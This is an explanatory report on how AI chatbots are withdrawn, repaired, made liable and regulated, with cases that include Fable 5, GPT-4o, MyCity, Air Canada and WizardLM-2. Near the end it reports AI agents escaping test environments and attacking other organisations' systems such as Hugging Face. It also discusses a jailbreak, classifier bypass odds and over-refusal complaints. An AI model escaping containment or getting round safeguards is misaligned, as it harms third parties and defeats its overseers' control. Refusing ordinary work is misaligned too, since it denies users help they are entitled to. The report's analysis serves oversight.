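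Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the government, because the old safeguards had prompted the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, written while the company was trying to repair its relations with the government.

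The government may have had another reason. According to Semafor, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that Anthropic blocks access to its products from China. Financial Express notes that it is unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. It was also unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Anthropic described Amazon's report in its posts but did not reproduce it, so readers have to choose between two interested parties' accounts of how serious the jailbreak was.

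### The return and the new classifier

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to bring it back to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's cloud platform the same day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. As before, blocked requests go to a weaker model, in this case Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

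"Over 99 per cent" leaves out a detail that matters, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance b of being blocked, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − bⁿ

If b is 99 per cent, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but if b is 99.9 per cent, the chance is under 10 per cent. Both rates would fit Anthropic's description if rounded down. In practice, attempts are not independent, and someone who triggers a classifier a hundred times is likely to attract attention. The figure also applies only to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

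Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms, but acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some of these false alarms are deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gives access to something in the margin instead of something dangerous. It had made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and had considered Amazon's jailbreak minor in this sense. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before.

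To avoid another dispute of this kind, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they go beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could find them, and how much work they would take to use. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first two measures. The scheme could help a company and a government discuss the same facts, although they might still score them differently. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, such as a jailbreak in active use against power grids, but it did not name a score at which it would take a model offline.

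### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

OpenAI had found in August 2025 that even a newer model can fail as a substitute. When it launched GPT-5, it made the model ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had rolled back a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, but many people still valued the model's warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o through anxiety and depression and called the change a bait-and-switch, in a post that got 10,000 upvotes. Other users complained of getting cheaper, less capable models than they were used to.

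On the Sunday after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it as an option for subscribers. OpenAI could restore the model this quickly because it still had it and the means to run it. According to Fortune (2026), Altman also told users that OpenAI would decide when to retire GPT-4o by watching how many people chose it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. The share was also higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, since most people used ChatGPT for free and couldn't select it.

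By then OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over GPT-4o, including seven filed in California in November 2025, which alleged that the model had caused suicides and delusions. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement. Falling use would have been reason enough to retire an old model, so it is unclear from the timing whether the lawsuits influenced the decision.

Fortune reports that some users were trying to keep GPT-4o by setting up their own versions at home. They were training these on answers from the original, which was still available through the API at the time. Such a copy may reproduce the model's tone, but it is an imitation because it lacks GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI could therefore end access to the original without being able to prevent people from building something similar.

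### What users wrote about losing a chatbot

In a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how people respond to such changes. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about two chatbots, according to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026). They looked at ChatGPT around the switch to GPT-5, and at Replika, an AI companion app, around a February 2023 update that abruptly removed erotic roleplay.

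The researchers classified posts from the 30 days before and after each change as positive, neutral or negative and identified the dominant emotion. They also looked for explicit expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts mentioning mental health, among those expressing attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

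Users of both chatbots described theirs as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Replika's users reacted more strongly, which makes sense because the company sells the app as a companion.

These percentages describe posts, and people are more likely to post when they are upset. Suppose a forum normally has 100 posts, 20 of them negative. If an update prompts 20 more unhappy people to write and nobody else changes their mind, the negative share rises from 20 to 33 per cent (40 of 120 posts). The whole increase for ChatGPT could come from members who had previously said nothing. They would still be unhappy, but the study can't show what share of all users they are. De Freitas expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user, and some may have had fewer friends offline to begin with. He also notes that the study measured language and did not diagnose anyone,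 so someone who writes "I'm depressed about this update" may be ill or merely annoyed.

The ChatGPT figures are also a poor measure of grief over GPT-4o alone. Some of the negative posts may have been about GPT-5's other faults. Within days of the launch, Altman also promised to restore the old model, so for most of the month after the change, users had reason to expect it back.

In another study, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest campaign and found that people wrote about the model much as they would about a dead friend, according to The Decoder. A campaign's hashtag mostly attracts people who care enough to join, so the posts are good evidence that such grief exists but don't show how common it is. The grief was not confined to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 reactions in Japanese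 and English.

This research gives companies a reason to withdraw a model gradually and with notice, since losing it may hurt people who are attached to it. But it also gives them a reason not to keep the model online, since a model that people can't bear to lose may be encouraging unhealthy dependence, which would then keep growing. De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI harmful in itself, because it can give people a sense of security, but he warns that it leaves users vulnerable to the decisions of the company that runs the AI.

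### Withdrawing a chatbot from one group

Replika's update had the same flaw as the Fable 5 suspension. Both restricted everyone because of a concern about one group. Italy's data protection authority had raised the risks to minors, but the company also removed the feature for adults in other countries. Some of those adults experienced the removal as a romantic rejection.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or imitated personalities, withdrew open-ended chat only from users under 18. It announced in October 2025 that the change would take effect by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and afterwards they could still use the characters for other things, such as making stories and videos. The company had faced lawsuits from families who blamed its characters for harm to their children, including a 14-year-old who had died by suicide.

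Such a withdrawal requires the company to know which users belong to the group, and Anthropic would have needed to know this too. Character.AI announced new age checks along with its ban. A lenient check lets teenagers claim to be adults, while a strict one excludes some adults or makes them show identification to a company that knows their private conversations. A mistake about a user's age is less serious for the company, however, than a breach of export law that carries criminal penalties. Character.AI had also given itself about four weeks to prepare, while Anthropic had only hours.

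### Who bears the cost

A suspension can seriously harm a company's business. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. Customers who can't get one company's best model may move to a rival. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions instead of charging for it separately as planned. Investors also warned that the freeze gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

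The effect of the suspension is hard to separate from that of ordinary competition, though. OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 anyway, and it too had to start by releasing to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration rather than a lasting defeat for the company.

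Legion made the strongest claim of harm to a dependent business. It said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. But the model had been available for only three days, so Legion can't have depended on it for long. It may have planned its product around Fable 5, in which case it lost an expected advantage more than an existing service. A hospital or bank that had used a model for two years would have a much better claim.

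The costs and benefits fall on different people, which helps explain why a company and a government can disagree even about the same facts. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to keep a model online while it investigates a possible fault. Let p be the chance that the fault is serious, H the harm it would then cause each day, and C the daily cost of taking the model offline. A withdrawal is worthwhile on average if:

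p × H > C, or p > C/H

If an interruption costs $20 million a day and a serious fault would cause $1 billion of harm a day, withdrawing the model is worthwhile when the chance of a serious fault is above 2 per cent. But the developer bears most of the cost of the interruption, through lost sales, and perhaps only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so its own threshold is about 20 per cent. If everyone agrees that the chance is 10 per cent, the developer has a financial reason to keep the model online, although withdrawing it would be better for society. A government has the opposite bias, because voters would blame it for a cyberattack but hardly notice the lost sales.

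H should include only the harm that withdrawing the model would prevent. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models for this reason, since an attacker who can get the same result from GPT-5.5 is not hindered when Fable 5 goes offline. A good substitute also reduces C. If Opus 4.8 could do three-quarters of the work, the interruption would cost $5 million a day in this example, and the threshold for society would fall to 0.5 per cent.

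A developer can therefore make a model easier to withdraw by preparing in advance, for instance by keeping an older model running and testing how well customers' software works after the switch. This takes up servers that could be running something else. Withdrawal is easiest before release, when no customer has built anything on the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage.

Fable 5 is better evidence than Tay that withdrawal is feasible. Microsoft took Tay offline in March 2016, before anyone relied on it. Anthropic removed Fable 5 within hours from its own services and those of several other companies, but the model was also new, and users could do most of the same work with an older one. Withdrawing a model that businesses have used for years, along with every older version that shares its fault, would be much harder. GPT-4o had been available for over a year when OpenAI first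 removed it. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days, even though only a small share of its users had protested and its replacement was already running.

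## Chatbots run by other organisations and copies that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on Anthropic's servers and those of a few partners, which cooperated. A chatbot on an airline's or a city's website is usually harder to correct, because the developer, the cloud platform and the deployer (here the airline or city) can each repair only their own part. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people may also have copies that it doesn't know about.

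### From the developer to the user

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights; which versions it offers; its rules for customers | The deployer's system prompt and documents |
| Cloud platform | Which models and versions it hosts; its own filters; customers' access | How the model was trained |
| Deployer | The system prompt; the documents; the choice of model and version; whether the chatbot is online | The weights of a hosted model |
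| User | The question; whether to act on the answer | Everything else |

A developer's repair can fail to reach users because deployers often keep using one version of a model. For instance, OpenAI offered versions of GPT-4o dated May, August and November 2024 through its API, and a deployer that chose one of these kept getting it after newer versions came out. Keeping one version is a sensible precaution, since a business that has tested its chatbot with that version knows roughly how it behaves. Deployers that had stayed with a 2024 version never received the flattering update of April 2025.

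But a fixed version doesn't receive repairs either, so any fault stays until the deployer tests and adopts a newer version or the developer retires the old one, usually after months of notice. Suppose 60 per cent of deployers always use the latest version and get a repair the day it is released, 30 per cent switch after three months of testing, and 10 per cent wait a year until the old version expires. The average delay is then about two months (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1), even if the developer made the repair in a day.

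A repair to the developer's own system prompt does not reach deployers. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing ChatGPT's system prompt, but a business using the same version through the API had its own prompt and would have had to wait for the rollback. A deployer can also undo a repair by accident. If it tells its chatbot always to be positive and never to contradict a customer, some of the flattery may return even after the developer has retrained the model.

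Deployers' documents are a further source of faults. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in these documents that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. A wrong answer may come from an outdated page, from a search that found the wrong passage, or from a model that didn't use the right one. A better model would help in the last case, but it might reproduce an outdated page more accurately. The developer is unlikely to notice such faults, because its tests don't cover matters like whether a shop in New York may refuse cash.

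### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot of this kind in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) presented it as a pilot that would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the contractor Nuvalence worked on it with the city's small business department.

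The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (29 March 2024) reported that the chatbot had said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All of this is illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. The answers varied, and Quartz got the correct one when it asked the voucher question. An official who tried that question once could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

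The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings on its page. It now called the chatbot "a beta product", told visitors to check the answers against the links provided, and advised them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when its reporters asked the chatbot on 2 April whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The city had probably changed the web page without adding the warning to the model's instructions.

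*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that in further tests on 3 April, the chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said, when asked, that a restaurant could serve cheese nibbled by a rodent, but recommended assessing the damage and telling customers. 21st Century Chronicle reports that a day later the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the wage had risen to $16. Microsoft said it was working with the city on the problems but would not say what was causing them.

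Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but said new technology improved this way. He had a point, but people ask a chatbot about the law because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a mistake. The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site had a feedback option and had given thousands of people accurate answers. The statement included no error rate, so the site could also have given thousands of inaccurate ones.

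The city could have measured the error rate without much work. If its lawyers had written 200 common questions with correct answers and staff had asked the chatbot each question five times, one person could have checked the 1,000 answers in a little over a working day, at 30 seconds each. The city could have repeated the test after every change and taken the chatbot off any subject where it did badly. Los Angeles had avoided much of the problem by using chatbots without a large language model and closely controlling their content, which made them less flexible but also less likely to make up laws.

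At a panel in March, before The Markup's investigation appeared, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned a chatbot that had misinformed an Air Canada passenger and said, "That can't happen to government."

The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. By January 2026, visitors had to accept its limitations before using it. That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the earlier reporting and suggested the cut. By 4 February the chatbot was gone, and its page carried a notice that the "beta test has ended".

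The chatbot had stayed online for about 22 months after its errors were first reported. It had been inaccurate all along, but the new mayor brought it up while looking for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, or 0.004 per cent of the gap. Much of that may already have been spent, since building the foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The removal was not a rejection of AI in general, as is clear from the title of City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

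Poor management may have contributed to the delay. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded in December 2025 that the city had managed MyCity as a whole poorly, including its oversight of contracts. The chatbot was a tiny part of that programme, which had cost $100 million, so the audit is only indirect evidence about the chatbot.

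### Deployers that acted sooner

The US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot, Tessa, offline in May 2023, about a day after the activist Sharon Maxwell wrote publicly that it had recommended losing weight and counting calories. Such advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and Maxwell had had one. The association withdrew Tessa even though it was about to close its human helpline and so had no good substitute.

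Tessa's fault came from a supplier. Researchers had designed the chatbot to give answers written in advance, but Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI as part of an upgrade. The association said it had not known about the change. A deployer that tests a chatbot only at launch can therefore offer the public a version it has never tested.

In January 2024 a chatbot run by the parcel delivery company DPD swore at a British customer and wrote a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of its online chat. Customers could still reach the company's staff, so the interruption caused them little trouble.

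New York also had a reasonable substitute, because the chatbot drew on web pages that anyone could read. When the city removed the chatbot, it sent visitors to its website instead. The disruption from removing it therefore doesn't explain why New York waited so much longer than the other two. Adams had promoted the chatbot personally, and withdrawing it would have been an embarrassing admission. Wrong answers about tips also cause less alarm than diet advice for someone with an eating disorder, though they may cost workers money.

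A deployer can also leave its chatbot online but stop it from making commitments. In 2026 Quinn, a chatbot at the car dealership BMW Toronto, offered a customer named Giacomelli $27,162.79 for his car, enough to pay off the balance owed on it. When Giacomelli asked for $28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian. Moments later, a salesperson called to revoke the offer because an AI had made it in error.

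The dealership noticed this mistake within minutes, faster than any of the other deployers here, but correcting it meant withdrawing an offer already made to the customer. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealership agreed to honour the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. People now handle such transactions, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). This seems a better repair than instructing the model to make more careful offers, because it doesn't depend on the model interpreting an instruction correctly.

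### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

BMW Toronto paid without a ruling against it, but Air Canada fought a similar claim and lost. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

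Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on behalf of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its information was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

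The airline had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summed this up as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and found it "remarkable". News reports often attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline. In Rivers's view the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part against another.

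That reasoning is awkward for deployers that rely on warnings, as New York did when it told visitors to check every answer. But the decision mentions no warning from Air Canada that its chatbot might be wrong, so it doesn't settle whether a clear one would have helped the airline. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on the terms of its contract without supplying them, and didn't explain why it thought it wasn't liable. Another company might do better, and as National Magazine observes, small claims courts probably won't set the lasting rules on AI and corporate liability. Moffatt's conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably not a large language model, although Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on that.

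Later rulings have not all favoured the person who complained, but two in Germany did. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a machine-written summary, a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for a false public statement that a German association received government money. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction over false claims in Google's AI Overviews, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

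The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a general chatbot. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm, the chatbot had given a wrong answer, insisted on it, and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court didn't treat this as a promise by the company. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), it found that the developer had taken reasonable care, such as using common methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors.

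The Chinese and Canadian decisions can be reconciled because both depended on reasonable care. An airline can reasonably be expected to know its own refund policy, while the developer of a general chatbot can't check every fact that users might ask about. By that standard, New York City resembled Air Canada, because its chatbot gave wrong answers about the city's own laws. The law differs between countries, though, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that liability is harder to assign when one company develops a tool and another uses it. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a supplier should share the cost.

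Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much like human employees. This would at least make the organisation that can switch the chatbot off pay for its errors. But small claims are a weak incentive. If one misled passenger in a hundred brought a case like Moffatt's, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$8 on average, while it kept about C$650 in extra fares from each of the other 99.

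### Weights that anyone can copy

A deployer can also run its chatbot on an open-weight model, using its own computers. It can then correct the model itself, even by retraining it, but the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their scheme for this reason.

A model's weights are files, and a downloaded copy works without any connection to the developer. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which fits on a phone. To recall the model, the developer would have to find everyone who has a copy and get them to delete it. If 1,000 people have copies and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting theirs, ten copies remain on average. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and someone with a single remaining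 copy can upload the model again.

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a family of models called WizardLM-2. The team withdrew the models within about a day because it had forgotten to test them for toxicity, as Microsoft's release process required. It apologised and promised to release them again after the test, but apparently never did. Other people had downloaded the weights before the withdrawal, and they soon put copies back online. This was probably legal because the team had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an "irrevocable" right to use and share the material.

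The forgotten test was not evidence that WizardLM-2 was toxic, and the copies may have done little harm. But if the test had later revealed a serious fault, Microsoft could not have recalled them. If the model had only been hosted, Microsoft could have taken it offline, run the test, and restored it the following week.

In the autumn of 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open models, had invented a rape accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had not intended Gemma for consumers asking factual questions. Gemma remained available to developers through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

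The removal was a reasonable response to the problem Google described, because people who just want to ask a question are much more likely to use a website than to install a model. But it did not change the model's tendency to invent accusations, so an app with a chatbot built on Gemma could still give its users the same false answer. Neither Google nor the senator would necessarily know that the app existed.

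The developer of an open model can still stop hosting the weights and ask sites that share models to remove copies, which makes the model harder to find. It can change the licence for future versions, though this doesn't cancel irrevocable rights to older versions. Gemma's terms in 2025 were stricter than Apache's, and allowed Google to end the licence of users who broke them and require those users to delete their copies. To enforce this, Google would first have to find the users. The developer can also warn people about a fault, but it may have no way of contacting those who downloaded the model.

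Publishing a better version is probably the most effective measure against accidental faults, such as making up crimes, because most people prefer a model without them. It is much less effective against misuse. Someone who wants a model to help with an attack will keep the old version because it lacks the new safeguards. A model that was harmless at release can also become dangerous later. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, for instance by connecting them to other software.

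The main argument for publishing a model's weights is that it helps outsiders find and repair faults without waiting for the developer. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result a month later. Outsiders could not have done this with a hosted model. Open weights also protect users from unwanted withdrawals. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who missed it could have kept using the original instead of training imitations.

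These are real advantages, but the same retraining can also remove a model's refusals, and outsiders are no better than the developer at getting repairs to existing copies. If the flaw is bias or excessive flattery, the benefit of having many people work on a model may still outweigh the harm from a few unrepaired copies. That is very unlikely if the model can design a pathogen.

### Answers that outlast a repair

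Even perfectly repairing every copy of a model would not change the answers it has already given. Moffatt had bought the tickets and flown by the time Air Canada noted the error in its chatbot. An employer who followed MyCity's advice and took workers' tips still owed them the money after the city removed the chatbot.

False answers can also spread faster than corrections. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the support chatbot of Cursor, a programming tool, invented a company policy and told customers about it, and that the story spread online before the company corrected it. The policy limited each subscription to one device, and some customers said they had cancelled because of it. Correct answers from the chatbot after that might not have reached the customers who had already left.

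A deployer can do more for such people than repair the chatbot. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that an organisation may have to investigate a wrong answer, find out whether other users received it, and remedy the harm. If Air Canada kept records of its chatbot's conversations, for instance, it could have searched them for the same answer about bereavement fares and offered refunds to the passengers who received it. Finding the affected users is much harder on a public website without user accounts, where the operator may not know who asked.

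Deleting an answer from one site, as xAI set out to do with Grok's antisemitic posts, leaves any copies in place. If someone copies a false answer onto another website, a different company's chatbot may find it in a search or learn it in training, and repeat it long after the original chatbot has stopped.

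## What authorities can order and how fast they act

Companies usually decide whether to correct a chatbot, but an authority can sometimes force them to. Depending on the law, the authority may demand information about a fault, require the company to correct it, or stop people from using the chatbot. A regulator can send questions within days, but a penalty may take years if the company challenges it in court.

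### Duties to report incidents

Some laws require developers to report failures without being asked. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. By default, these include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act's only deadline for reporting is "without undue delay", but a voluntary Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

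California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Sidhu and colleagues compare the laws' definitions and some of their deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; death; serious security breach; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a security breach; 2 for infrastructure |
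| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Companies that supply high-risk systems | The same harms, without a separate category for security breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |

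California's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer, without requiring harm, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Most public chatbot failures therefore don't have to be reported in California. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler and Grok's images of undressed women all fall outside the state's definition. The images could count in the EU, where a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights is enough. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to classify under California's definition because nobody is known to have been injured. It would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI seriously enough.

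The deadlines are also better suited to investigating faults than to protecting users from them. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o about five days after releasing the faulty update, so a report on the fifteenth day would have come too late to help any user. Authorities can still use such reports to find problems that several companies share or that one company keeps having.

### Questions that companies must answer

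The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he represents model developers and dealt with the AI Office directly.

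One set of requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, however, a developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

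The AI Office soon sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions because their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It wrote to them again on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

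Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that her staff had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Reporting deadlines don't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed, because the time only starts to run once it has.

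It is also uncertain whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. The Commission could reply that the agents damaged other organisations' live systems, which lawmakers did not mean to exempt as testing. No court has ruled on the question. It matters less for ordinary chatbots, because the exemption ends when the model is released to the public.

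In Britain, the regulator Ofcom sent Meta, TikTok and X formal demands in February 2026 for statistics on harmful content and how they moderated it. X objected that complying would take months and cost millions of pounds, according to The Insider's *Meta, TikTok и X проиграли суд в Великобритании*. The companies challenged the demands in court and lost on 30 October. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the court will overrule Ofcom's view of what information it needs only if that view is irrational. A company that calls a demand disproportionate must prove how much extra work it would cause. The ruling should make later demands quicker to enforce, but this dispute took eight months.

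California had a similar problem. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that by November his office was complaining that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI described its efforts as extensive and transparent, and pointed to the technical reports it had published. Both statements may be true, since a company can publish a lot without answering an investigator's specific questions.

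Authorities can also learn of violations through reports and complaints. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels at the AI Office. Insiders can report a violation anonymously. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain about its developer, which gives them some recourse when they can't fix a fault themselves. Members of the public have to identify themselves, and they can complain about AI systems but not about the special duties of model developers. A ChatGPT user could complain that the chatbot had failed to identify itself as a machine, but not that OpenAI had assessed the model's risks badly.

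### Orders to correct a model

Article 14, the AI Act's best-known provision on human control, applies to high-risk systems, not ordinary chatbots. It requires the designers of high-risk systems to let people oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, disregarding their output and stopping them. Examples include systems that companies use to select job applicants and systems that banks use to assess whether someone can repay a loan. A chatbot could fall into this class if an employer used it to rank candidates, but not merely because it answers the public's questions. Lawmakers have postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since August 2026, ordinary chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

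The Commission's main power over the models behind chatbots comes from Article 93. It can request that a developer comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, it can begin a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises instead. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists evaluating a model among the Commission's new powers, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on the developer's own tests.

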